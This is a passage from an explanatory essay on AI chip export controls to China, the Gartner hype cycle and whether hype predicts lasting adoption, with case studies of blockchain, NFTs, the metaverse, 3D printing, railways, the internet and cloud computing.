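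Barkin and colleagues worry much less about politicians who want conditions instead of a pause. A developer can continue by paying to upgrade the grid or change the cooling design, which gives the neighbours part of what they asked for.

### American controls on AI chips

The most ambitious restriction on AI has been the United States' limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022. Chinese companies have partly got round the limits by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia. Opponents of the controls could cite this as proof that restricting an activity only moves the activity elsewhere.

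A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close the gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to avoid the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
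2. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
3. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
4. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

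Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,975 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports the expected effect on two Chinese developers, citing unnamed people familiar with them. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and the new rule could push it into 2027. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The controls therefore don't account for the whole delay.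 These are also forecasts, and Moonshot benefits if Washington thinks its rules do too much damage to trade or too little to Chinese AI, depending on what the company wants Washington to do next.

The gap in computing power is easier to see. The research group Epoch AI used satellite pictures and company disclosures to estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Its *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI calculated that this is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing single buildings can exaggerate a national gap, since China could spread its chips over more sites, but the chips are scarce.

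Huawei makes too little of the fast memory that AI chips need, and it gets less computing out of each gigabyte than Nvidia does. Epoch AI estimated both shortfalls, and multiplying them gives the approximate gap in total output between the two companies.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte | nearly 3 times | 9 times |
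| Implied lead in total output | about 200 times | about 100 times |

American controls are one cause of both shortfalls, because they also cover memory and the machines that make advanced chips. Other causes would remain without the controls. Nvidia had a long head start. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for several more years whenever they can get them.

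Chinese AI has kept improving despite the restrictions. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes major Chinese advances in July. Four days after the new rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says matches models three or four times its size. Such efficiency has been especially useful while chips are scarce. Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips were handling substantial traffic for one of its models (TechNode, December 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*).

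The strongest argument against the controls is that they help Huawei. A Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips has to use Huawei's, report the faults and pay for the repairs, which is roughly how Nvidia's own software became good. American suppliers also lose customers. The Business Times reported that by late November data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen by 7% in under a month. Other customers will soon rent the chips, so the rule partly changes who uses them.

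The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues the opposite. It calculates that if the United States sold China three million H200s, an improved version of the H100, in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If so, the controls deny China the equivalent of two years or more of its own chip production, and Huawei would need many loyal customers to make that up quickly.

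## Whether hype predicts lasting adoption

Governments can slow a technology that people want, but a forecast that AI will spread also assumes that people will keep wanting it. When AI shares fall or a company drops its AI project, some who assume this take it as a good sign, saying that every great technology went through a slump before it succeeded. They usually cite the hype cycle, a curve published by the research firm Gartner, in which expectations soar, collapse and then recover as a technology finds real uses. Hype here means publicity and expectations that run ahead of what anyone has shown the technology can do.

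### From Fosdick's graph to Gartner's curve

The curve began as advice to managers of corporate computing departments. In *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, Howard Fosdick (1992) drew a graph with one line for a technology's usefulness to these departments and another for its publicity (articles, conferences, analysts' talks and advertisements). Publicity peaked well before usefulness did. IBM's database program DB2, for example, got most of its attention between 1983 and 1985, but it became usable only in 1987. By the time it dominated its market in 1990, the trade press had moved on.

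Fosdick blamed hype on people with something to sell. Magazines needed headlines, vendors needed fashionable products, and he admitted that he could earn good money for a talk on trends but not for one on DB2. He also admitted that he could not verify the graph with numbers. He drew the usefulness line for "a technology that succeeds", and his three examples (DB2, the operating system UNIX, and expert systems, an early kind of AI built on explicit rules) all found lasting uses. The graph cannot show whether a technology will succeed, because Fosdick assumed success when he drew it.

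In 1995 Jackie Fenn, then in her first year as an analyst at Gartner, turned the idea into a single curve. Gartner now describes its five stages roughly like this:

1. Innovation trigger: a breakthrough attracts the press, often before anyone has a usable product.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: a number of successes get publicity, often alongside many failures. Some companies act, but many do not.
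3. Trough of disillusionment: trials disappoint, interest fades and some suppliers fail.
4. Slope of enlightenment: suppliers release better products, and more companies learn what the technology is good for.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

Fortune (2016) called Gartner's hype cycle the technology industry's shorthand for a "path to adoption". But the curve's vertical axis shows visibility or expectations, not users. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) shows adoption as a separate curve that rises later. Linden and Fenn wrote that almost nobody has adopted a technology at the peak of its hype. Often far fewer than 5% of potential users have it when the hype curve starts to rise again after its trough, and about 30% do at the plateau.

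Gartner's analysts also change what they measure as a technology moves along the curve. Linden and Fenn explained that hype mostly determines a technology's position in the early stages, while performance and adoption count for more later. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists share prices, media mentions and clients' enquiries among the evidence. The left half of the curve therefore resembles Fosdick's publicity line and the right half his usefulness line. The switch happens around the trough, which is where a forecaster most needs to know which technologies will rise. A technology gets onto the slope largely by gaining users, so the fact that technologies on the slope gain users is unsurprising and doesn't help predict whether a product still in the trough will gain them.

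### Disappointment as a promise of success

David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrency, complains that Bitcoin's supporters use the hype cycle curve to explain away failure by presenting each slump as a stage on the way up. Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026) makes the same complaint about technology companies in general, saying they describe a failed product as one that hasn't reached its plateau yet.

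Used like this, the hype cycle is a small version of the inevitability argument, because people can read both good and bad news as confirmation that the technology will spread. No deadline can refute it either, since Linden and Fenn allowed two years to two decades for a technology to move through the cycle, and The Irish Times reports that Gartner's Mark Raskino estimated 10 to 30 years.

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies would "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, but they did not say that recovery was inevitable. They described "ghost" technologies, which work but attract too few users, "extinct" ones, which usually lose out to a rival before they reach the plateau, and "phoenix" ones, including AI, which keep swinging between enthusiasm and disappointment. Gerard is therefore unfair to suggest that Gartner only admitted in 2018 that technologies could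 fail. But he is right about the drawing, which is all that most people see and which shows a single line ending on the plateau.

The 2003 examples also show how hard it is to classify a technology while its adoption is still under way. Linden and Fenn's ghosts included video on demand, which is now an ordinary way to watch television. Text messaging, by contrast, had already spread without much of a peak or a trough. They also thought digital signatures needed regulation before they could spread, which conflicts with the view that rules can only hinder a technology.

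Technologies can also move backwards along the curve. *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (THE Journal, 2024) reported that Gartner had returned cloud AI services (AI that customers rent over the internet) from the slope to the trough in 2024, after customers had problems with capacity, reliability and changing costs. Gartner thought these might be growing pains, but even if they were, reaching the slope had not guaranteed steady progress.

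### Testing the curve

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) checked the hype cycle curve against Gartner's records. They found inconsistencies in the reports and suggested that researchers could add peaks and disappointments to existing models of a technology's life without necessarily keeping the hype cycle.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), republished by Machine Learning Times, Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, reviewed Gartner's old hype cycle charts after finding no earlier review. Some technologies on the 1995 chart, such as object-oriented programming, had become so common that nobody remarked on them, while "emergent computing" had disappeared. Gartner had thought speech recognition was nearly ready, but it took decades longer.

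Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* reports that Mullany went through all seventeen of Gartner's emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. A technology can miss some of the stages simply because Gartner noticed it late. Gerard points out that smartphones appeared on the slope in 2006 without having been at the peak.

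In 2024 The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work using Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide use. Of those that slump, six in ten do not recover. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a slump, while carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for every home slumped and did not recover.

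Combining the two estimates shows how many technologies enter the trough at all. If both describe the same 100 technologies, then 20 completed the cycle, and those 20 must be the four in ten that climbed out. The number that fell in, *T*, follows:

$$0.4\,T = 20 \quad\text{so}\quad T = 50$$

| What happened | Technologies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fell into the trough and recovered | 20 |
| Fell into the trough and did not recover | 30 |
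| Never entered the trough | 50 |

So a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to leave it. Whether a slump is a bad sign depends on how many of the 50 technologies that never had one became widely used, and The Economist does not give that figure. If 20 did, the success rate is 40% with or without a slump, so a slump has no predictive value. If 35 did, the rate without a slump is 70%, and a slump is a bad sign. If only five did, the rate is 10%, and a slump is a good sign, perhaps because people are disappointed only by technologies that matter to them.

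The sum is invalid if The Economist counted the fifth among all breakthrough technologies and the six in ten only among those on Gartner's charts. Also, some of the 30 may have slumped recently, and if ten of them recover later, the recovery rate rises from 40% to 60%. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that because the data are "vibe-based" it is hard to say much definitively. The figures are still good enough to refute "disappointment comes before success" as a general rule, but they can't support a precise forecast about any one technology.

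The Economist suggested "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI than the hype cycle. At the time, 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, slightly fewer than earlier that year. By December 2026 a quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune, though the two surveys may have asked slightly different questions. This growth is compatible with a four-in-ten chance of success, since technologies with those odds often succeed.

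### Why the pattern seems familiar

Mullany attributed the curve's appeal to two tricks of memory. One is survivorship bias, which means judging by the successes because the failures have been forgotten. Suppose that 100 technologies fall into the trough and 40 recover, as in The Economist's estimate. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that people remember 90% of the recoveries, since they use those products every day, but only 10% of the failures. They will remember 36 recoveries and six failures. Even if they remember each of those cases correctly, they will put the recovery rate at 86%, more than double the true figure.

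The other is hindsight bias, the tendency to remember past predictions as better than they were. In 1975 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported an experiment in which students estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked later, the students tended to recall having given higher chances than they really had to the events they believed had happened. Someone who lived through the dot-com crash of 2000 may likewise remember having known that the internet would recover, even though a reasonable person could have been unsure at the time.

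Failures can also be too easy to remember. The Segway, a self-balancing scooter that Steve Jobs thought would be as big a deal as the personal computer, is famous because it failed so publicly. Critics who compare AI to the Segway and the metaverse are choosing examples as selectively as enthusiasts who compare it to railways and the internet.

### How far hype should move a forecast

Hype is evidence of lasting adoption only if technologies that last attract it more often than technologies that fail. Probability theory gives the size of the effect. The odds that a technology will last, once a forecaster learns that it is getting heavy hype, are

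$$\frac{P(\text{lasts}\mid\text{hype})}{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{hype})}=\frac{P(\text{lasts})}{P(\text{fails})}\times\frac{P(\text{hype}\mid\text{lasts})}{P(\text{hype}\mid\text{fails})}$$

To estimate the odds that a heavily hyped technology will last, a forecaster starts with the odds for technologies in general and multiplies them by how many times more common heavy hype is among technologies that last than among those that fail. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 new technologies last, and 60 of those 100 got heavy hype. The forecast then depends on how many of the 900 failures also got heavy hype.

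| Share of failures with heavy hype | Lasting technologies with hype | Failures with hype | Chance that a technology with hype lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 720 | 8% |
| 60% | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| 20% | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 5% | 60 | 45 | 57% |

Without any information about hype, a technology's chance of lasting is 10%. That chance stays the same for a hyped technology if hype is equally common among successes and failures, and falls if hype is more common among failures. Even if hype is three times as common among technologies that last, three-quarters of hyped technologies still fail. A hyped technology is more likely to last than fail only if hype is more than nine times as common among those that last.

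Among all inventions, the hyped ones are probably more likely to last, because most failures never attract attention. But people arguing about AI compare it with railways, the internet, blockchain and the metaverse, which all had enormous publicity. Within that group, hype can't distinguish the technologies that lasted from those that didn't. The published tests don't help much in estimating how much hype raises the odds of lasting adoption, because they start from Gartner's charts, which list only technologies that analysts already thought worth watching.

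A better argument that hype predicts lasting adoption is that it pays for infrastructure that remains after the bubble bursts. The Economist describes how investors lost fortunes when Britain's railway bubble burst in the nineteenth century, but the companies used the capital to finish the track. The crash of 2000 bankrupted 135 large internet companies, but the fibre-optic cables left behind later carried the internet. The economics writer Noah Smith expects AI to follow the same pattern, with a giant build-out, a huge bust and a slow revival. This explanation can be checked, but it works only if the infrastructure is still useful when demand returns. Railway track and buried cable last for decades, but after a long bust AI chips would be nearly worthless, and only the buildings and power connections would help later companies.

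### Better evidence than publicity

Fosdick thought that for-profit conferences could help managers learn about promising technologies, but that they did not prove anyone was using those technologies or ever would. He advised managers to ask the vendor for customers who had used the product successfully, check with those customers, and look for a non-profit users' group. This was sensible advice for a single purchase, and the equivalent for a forecast about a whole society is to look for use that would continue after the publicity ended.

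Repeat use is the most informative measure of lasting adoption, and sign-ups are a poor substitute. Two services could each sign up 1,000 people a month for a year, with one losing half its users every month and the other losing a tenth. Their sign-up totals would be the same, but the first would shrink much faster once the publicity stopped and nobody new arrived.

| | Half leave each month | A tenth leave each month |
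|---|---|---|
| Total sign-ups after a year | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users at the end of the year | 2,000 | 7,200 |
| Users six months after sign-ups stop | 31 | 3,800 |

Sign-up counts can mislead, because two products could each truthfully report 12,000 sign-ups even if one had almost no users left eighteen months after launch. Repeat use and continued payment can mislead too. Employees may open a program every day because their employer counts how often they do, and subscribers may keep paying for an assistant because it came with an office package, as some of Microsoft's Australian customers did.

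Surveys of intentions are weaker evidence still. Gartner (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expect to within two years. The 17% is a generous count of use, since a single small deployment is enough to qualify. Gartner also forecasts that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, which is a reason not to count expected deployments as actual ones.

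Adoption can also depend on a subsidised price. If a service costs $30 a month to provide and sells for $10, a million subscribers show that a million people think it is worth $10. Many of them may leave at $30, but the provider may never have to charge that. If its costs halve every year, they will fall below $10 in about nineteen months, and it will no longer need the subsidy. Governments subsidised solar panels for years before the panels became cheap enough to sell without help. Use that depends on a subsidy is therefore weak evidence of lasting adoption, and whether it is evidence of failure depends on the trend in costs.

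Gerard proposes looking for work that couldn't have happened without the technology. He attributes this test to Fosdick, who asked only for customers who could say it had worked for them. Gerard's version is useful against a product that has no such work to show after ten years, which is his criticism of blockchain. It is too strict for general use, since email mostly did what letters and faxes had done, only faster and more cheaply. A fairer test is what people do when they lose the technology. If they go back to the old method without minding much, it was at most a convenience. If they pay more, work worse or go to some trouble to get it back, they depend on it. Italy's block on ChatGPT was an accidental trial of this, and many Italians seem to have looked for ways around it within days.

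All these measures can be taken only once a technology has users, so they come too late to judge one at the peak that Linden and Fenn described, when hardly anyone has adopted it. A legislator at that stage has a further reason to start with a duty to report accidents, since a public subsidy or a new licensing agency would require spending a lot of money on the assumption that the technology will last.

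## Blockchain, NFTs and other technologies expected to be everywhere

People who doubt that generative AI will last usually compare it with blockchain, NFTs (non-fungible tokens) and the metaverse, while people who expect it to last compare it with railways and the internet. All of these were heavily hyped, so a better guide to why some lasted is what people used them for before and after the hype.

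### The forecasts for blockchain

A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers, which add entries in linked batches so that nobody can alter an old one unnoticed. Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency, uses one to let strangers pay each other without a bank keeping the accounts.

By the mid-2010s many executives expected companies and governments to keep ordinary records on blockchains too. For the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), 816 executives and experts in information technology estimated when various technologies would become mainstream. Of these, 58% expected blockchains to store a tenth of the world's gross domestic product by 2025, and 73% expected some government to have collected tax through one by then. According to the Forum's *Blockchain* (2017), Don and Alex Tapscott, who wrote a paper on the subject for the Forum, argued that year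 that blockchain could soon lead to a second internet that would change society more than the first.

The forecast of a tenth of world output was too high by a factor of nearly three, even on the most generous count. All cryptocurrencies were worth about $4 trillion at the market's peak in October 2025, or about 3.5% of a year's world output. Almost all of that was the price of coins, and very little represented the contracts and business records that the Forum also expected blockchains to handle.

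Businesses had shown little interest in blockchain from the start. In a Gartner (2018) survey, 1% of chief information officers reported any adoption, 8% were experimenting or planning to start soon, and 77% had no interest or no plans.

### TradeLens

TradeLens, a platform for tracking shipping containers, was the best-known business blockchain. In January 2018, IBM and the Danish shipping company Maersk announced a joint venture to build it, with Maersk to own 51% and IBM 49% (Hackett, 2018, *IBM and Maersk Are Creating a New Blockchain Company*). The companies said that replacing paperwork in world trade could save billions of dollars. Maritime Professional's *Maersk, IBM to Launch Blockchain Joint Venture* (2018) noted that success would depend on persuading shippers, freight forwarders, rival carriers, ports and customs offices to join.

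IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020) announced that two of Maersk's largest rivals were sharing their data on TradeLens, bringing its coverage to nearly half of the world's ocean container cargo. The platform had tracked 30 million shipments by then and had more than 175 member organisations. By the time it shut down, it had handled over 70 million containers and 36 million documents, according to ISG Research's *Foundational blockchain founders as TradeLens shuts down*.

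On 29 November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens and take it offline by the end of March 2023. Maersk (2022) said that the platform worked, but that "full global industry collaboration" had not come about and TradeLens could not meet the financial expectations for an independent business. The company gave no figure for its losses.

The carriers' data reached the platform automatically, whether or not anybody found it useful. But TradeLens also needed paying customers, and PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens* gives several explanations for why it had too few. Javier Gallardo, who runs the data exchange for the port of Barcelona and had worked with TradeLens, said that customers wanted to trace their cargo but not at that price, and that older technology might have done the job for less. TradeLens also asked terminals and forwarders for data and offered little in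 return. Andrés Garrido, the head of a start-up that sells blockchain software for logistics, said that forwarders suspected Maersk of wanting to cut them out of the business. He blamed the business model rather than the technology, but Gallardo's point about cost is a criticism of the technology too.

Najati, in *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*, also blames poor engagement, unclear governance and worries about confidentiality. He compares TradeLens to a shared pasture or fishery, which lasts only if its users help to make the rules. The forwarders' suspicions fit this comparison well. A blockchain can assure rivals that nobody has altered a record, but the forwarders feared what Maersk would do with accurate records.

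A lack of legislation was also part of the problem. The consultancy HFS Research points out that many governments did not recognise possession of a digital bill of lading, the document that gives its holder a claim to the cargo, so traders still needed a paper one. Britain's law recognising digital bills took effect in September 2023, about six months after TradeLens went offline.

Similar projects closed. We.trade, which belonged to 12 European banks, shut in May 2022 after failing to raise enough money, according to the International Chamber of Commerce. Contour, a trade-finance network, acquired We.trade's rule book that September and ceased operating the following year. Najati lists Walmart Canada's system for checking freight invoices among the failures, although the *Harvard Business Review* had reported in 2022 that it cut disputed invoices from 70% to almost none. A single large buyer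 can require its hauliers to use one system, but Maersk had to persuade its competitors to do so.

### The Australian exchange

In 2016–17, the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) began a project to replace CHESS, the 1990s system that records who owns Australian shares and settles trades in them. The replacement would use a distributed ledger, a type of shared record that includes blockchains, and was to go live in April 2023.

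On 10 February 2022 ASX told investors that the project was "progressing well". Six weeks later it said that a delay was likely, and on 17 November it stopped work. In an outside review, the consultancy Accenture had estimated that the software was only 63% complete and could not say when it would be finished. ASX (2022) reported Accenture's finding that ASX's requirements interacted with the application and the underlying ledger in overly complex ways. Staff at ASX and its supplier, Digital Asset, had also worked so separately that they disagreed about how far along the project was.

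ASX wrote off A$245–255 million. Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project* puts the total waste at around A$350 million, including an estimated A$100 million that trading firms had spent preparing for the new system. A fund of up to A$70 million later compensated some of the firms, which shifted part of the loss but didn't add to it.

The replacement uses conventional technology. Its first part went live on 20 April 2026, and ASX expects to spend another A$270–320 million on the second by 2029, according to Business News Australia's *ASX agrees to pay $20.5m penalty over misleading statements*. After the failed overhaul, the exchange had several trading outages and settlement delays, and the regulator made it hold an extra A$150 million in capital, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's ASX says 'turning point' reached after trading outages*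 (2026).

Large computer projects often fail even when they don't use a blockchain, and the poor coordination that Accenture found could have made an ordinary project fail. Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?* mentions stock exchanges in Germany and Switzerland that use the technology for less complicated tasks. But an exchange has little need for a blockchain's main advantage, which is that users don't have to trust one party to keep the records. Brokers already trust ASX to keep the register, and ASX would still have run the new system.

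Australian regulators acted against ASX's publicity for the ledger but never banned the ledger itself. In July 2026 a court ordered ASX to pay A$20.5 million for its "progressing well" statement, plus A$3 million towards the regulator's costs, according to ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026). Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court penalises Australian share market operator over misleading statement* (2026) reported that ASX admitted it had lacked reasonable grounds for the statement at the time. Ordinary law on misleading investors can thus punish hype, though in this case it took more than four years.

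### NFTs

An NFT is a unique entry on a blockchain that records who owns it and usually points to something else, such as a digital picture. Buying one does not normally give the buyer copyright in the picture, and it does not stop others from copying it.

NFT trading grew from less than $100 million in 2020 to about $25 billion in 2021, according to DappRadar, a company that tracked the market. Christie's sold an NFT by the artist Beeple for $69 million in March 2021. In January 2022 the investment bank Jefferies forecast that NFTs would be worth more than $80 billion in 2025.

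NFT trading peaked at $17 billion in January 2022 and fell 97% to $466 million in September, according to Dune Analytics data. Some of the January trading was fake, because users of a new marketplace sold NFTs to themselves to collect rewards for trading volume. OpenSea, then the largest marketplace, handled about $5 billion that month. Even if only OpenSea's January sales were real, the market shrank by more than 90% in eight months.

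DappRadar counted just under $4 billion of NFT trading in the first nine months of 2025. People still made about 18 million trades in the third quarter, mostly of collectibles and game items, at an average of less than $90. DappRadar closed that November because it could no longer cover its costs. By then, all NFTs together were worth a few billion dollars, a small fraction of what Jefferies had forecast.

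Most NFT buyers wanted to resell. In March 2021 the entrepreneur Sina Estavi paid $2.9 million for an NFT of the first tweet, which anyone could read for free. When he put it up for auction a year later, the best offer was about $280.

Regulation did not cause the collapse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought its first case against an NFT seller in August 2023, when the market had been down for more than a year. The European Union's main crypto law largely excludes tokens that are truly unique.

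### Cryptocurrency and stablecoins

Two uses of blockchain have survived, so it was not a complete failure. One is cryptocurrency. Few people buy groceries with Bitcoin, but many hold it as an investment. Its price fell by more than three-quarters between November 2021 and November 2022, then rose to a record of about $126,000 in October 2025. Forecasts made in 2022 that it would disappear were wrong, and so were forecasts that it would replace ordinary money. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but most people ignored it, and in 2025 the country dropped the requirement that businesses accept it.

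In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to earn coins by adding entries to the blockchain. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from almost half in April 2021 to nothing in July, but was back at about a fifth by January 2022, as miners resumed in secret. The ban more than halved China's share, and much of the lost share went to the United States.

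Stablecoins, the other survivor, are tokens that a company promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and backs with reserves such as government debt. By the autumn of 2025 about $300 billion of them were in circulation. Traders use most of them to move in and out of other cryptocurrencies, but people in countries with high inflation, such as Argentina and Nigeria, also use them to hold dollars that their banks won't provide. People don't generally buy stablecoins expecting the price to rise, but some have still failed. TerraUSD, which relied on a sister token instead of ordinary reserves, collapsed in May 2022, and holders of the two tokens lost about $40 billion.

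Governments responded with stablecoin laws. European rules took effect in June 2024, and several exchanges stopped offering Tether, the largest stablecoin, to Europeans because its issuer had not sought approval. A US law passed in July 2025 requires issuers to hold full reserves and publish their contents monthly. Much of the industry had lobbied for the law because banks and shops would be more willing to handle a regulated token. A broader US bill, the Clarity Act, would have settled which agency oversees other cryptocurrencies. Its failure in the Senate in September 2026 was a blow to crypto enthusiasts, according to *AI does and does not want to be regulated* (Kitson, 2026). They evidently thought that what Congress did would affect how well their technology spread.

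### The metaverse and home 3D printing

The metaverse was supposed to be a shared virtual world where people would work, shop and meet, mostly through headsets. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and Zuckerberg hoped a billion people would use the metaverse within a decade. In February 2022, Gartner forecast that a quarter of the world's people would spend at least an hour a day there by 2026.

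Meta's virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in the autumn of 2022, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. The division that makes Meta's headsets lost about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025, though part of that paid for smart glasses, which have sold better. Virtual worlds remain popular as games. Roblox, which started in 2006 and needs no headset, had about 150 million daily users in late 2025, less than a tenth of the two billion people in Gartner's forecast.

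Office workers already had video calls, which needed no headset and showed their colleagues' real faces. No law prevented the metaverse from spreading. American regulators sued in 2022 to stop Meta from buying the maker of a virtual fitness app, but a judge refused to block the purchase.

Home 3D printing had a similar boom a decade earlier. Printers that build plastic objects layer by layer became cheap around 2012, and enthusiasts predicted one in every home. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 81% of respondents expected 3D printers to make 5% of all consumer products by 2025. In 2013 the manufacturer Stratasys paid about $400 million in shares for MakerBot, the best-known maker of home printers, and within two years it had written off much of that value. When most households need a plastic part, a shop can usually deliver a better-finished one the next day for less money.

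Home 3D printing has come back as a hobby, although The Economist includes it among the technologies that have not come back. Manufacturers shipped more than a million low-cost printers in the first quarter of 2025, and factories use larger machines to make hearing aids, dental moulds and aircraft parts. Governments have mostly restricted one use, printing guns, and not the printers themselves.

### Railways, the internet and cloud computing

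British railways carried paying passengers well before the investment mania of the mid-1840s. The line between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830 and carried more than 400,000 people in its first full year. During the mania, investors rushed in and Parliament approved thousands of miles of new line, about a third of which was never built. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but passenger journeys rose from about 70 million in 1850 to more than 300 million in 1870 and over a billion in 1900.

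Parliament regulated the railways from the start, since each company needed its own Act to force landowners to sell. An 1844 law required new lines to run at least one train a day with covered seats for the poorest passengers at no more than a penny a mile. After a crash near Armagh killed about 80 people in 1889, Parliament made better brakes and signalling compulsory. The railways kept growing, and the 1844 law helped poorer people afford to use them.

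In the 1990s, internet enthusiasts expected everyone to do all their shopping online within a couple of years. Technology shares then lost more than three-quarters of their value between March 2000 and October 2002. Pets.com, a symbol of the bubble, closed in November 2000, but Chewy, which also sells pet food online, now has sales of around $12 billion a year. The share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005. Online sales grew every year, and their share of American retail sales rose from about 1% in 2000 to 16% in 2024, so shopping has been moving online as the enthusiasts expected, but decades more slowly.

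The internet is the best precedent for people who want light rules. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users post, and in 1998 it barred new taxes on internet access. European countries adopted stricter privacy laws in the same years, and their citizens went online in similar numbers, but the largest internet companies grew up in the United States. The light rules may have had more effect on who supplied the technology than on whether people used it.

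Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers over the internet, grew without a bust. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, and its cloud sales grew from $3 billion in 2013 to $108 billion in 2024. According to The Economist, the rise happened without euphoria. Gartner put cloud computing at the "peak of inflated expectations" in 2009, but no collapse in use or investment followed.

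Cloud computing spread because renting servers can be cheaper than owning them. Suppose an online shop needs 100 servers in December and ten in every other month. If it buys servers, it must own 100 all year, or 1,200 server-months. If it rents, it pays for only 100 + 11 × 10 = 210. Renting is cheaper as long as a rented server-month costs less than 5.7 times an owned one. Governments adapted their rules to the cloud and did not try to stop it. In 2011, the United States set up a security approval scheme that made it easier for its agencies to buy cloud services.

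### What the lasting technologies had in common

Most of the technologies that lasted were ones that ordinary people or firms used repeatedly, that did something clearly better than existing tools, and that users wanted even when the price was not rising. Most of those that did not last lacked these traits.

| | Repeated use | Clear advantage over existing tools | Demand without a rising price |
|---|---|---|---|
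| Railways | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud computing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stablecoins | Yes | For traders and where money is unstable | Yes |
| Bitcoin | Mostly holding, little spending | For a few users | Mostly no |
| TradeLens | Yes, but few paid | Small for the price | Yes |
| NFTs | Mostly resale | No | Mostly no |
| Metaverse | In games | Only in games | Yes |
| Home 3D printing | By hobbyists | For unusual parts | Yes |

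Whether a technology spreads depends mostly on its advantage over existing tools. A coach from London to Edinburgh took almost two days in the 1830s, and by about 1850 a train took around twelve hours. TradeLens competed with email and ordinary databases, and the metaverse competed with video calls. When a technology had an advantage for a small group, that group kept using it, as hobbyists did with 3D printers.

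Why a rising price makes demand fragile takes a little arithmetic. Someone who holds an asset gets a yearly benefit *u* from it, in income or pleasure, and expects its price *P* to rise by a fraction *g* each year. Holding it is worthwhile if the two together match the return *r* that the money would earn elsewhere:

$$\frac{u}{P}+g=r \quad\text{so}\quad P=\frac{u}{r-g}$$

For a picture that gives its owner $10 of pleasure a year, when money earns 5% elsewhere, the highest sensible price is as follows.

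| Expected change in price each year | Highest sensible price |
|---|---|
| Up 4% | $1,000 |
| None | $200 |
| Down 5% | $100 |

If 80% of an NFT's price comes from buyers expecting it to rise, the price falls by 80% when they stop expecting that, even if they enjoy the picture as much as before. If the picture gives them no pleasure, the price falls to zero. A railway passenger uses up her ticket and cannot resell it, so the crash in railway shares did not make her journey less useful.

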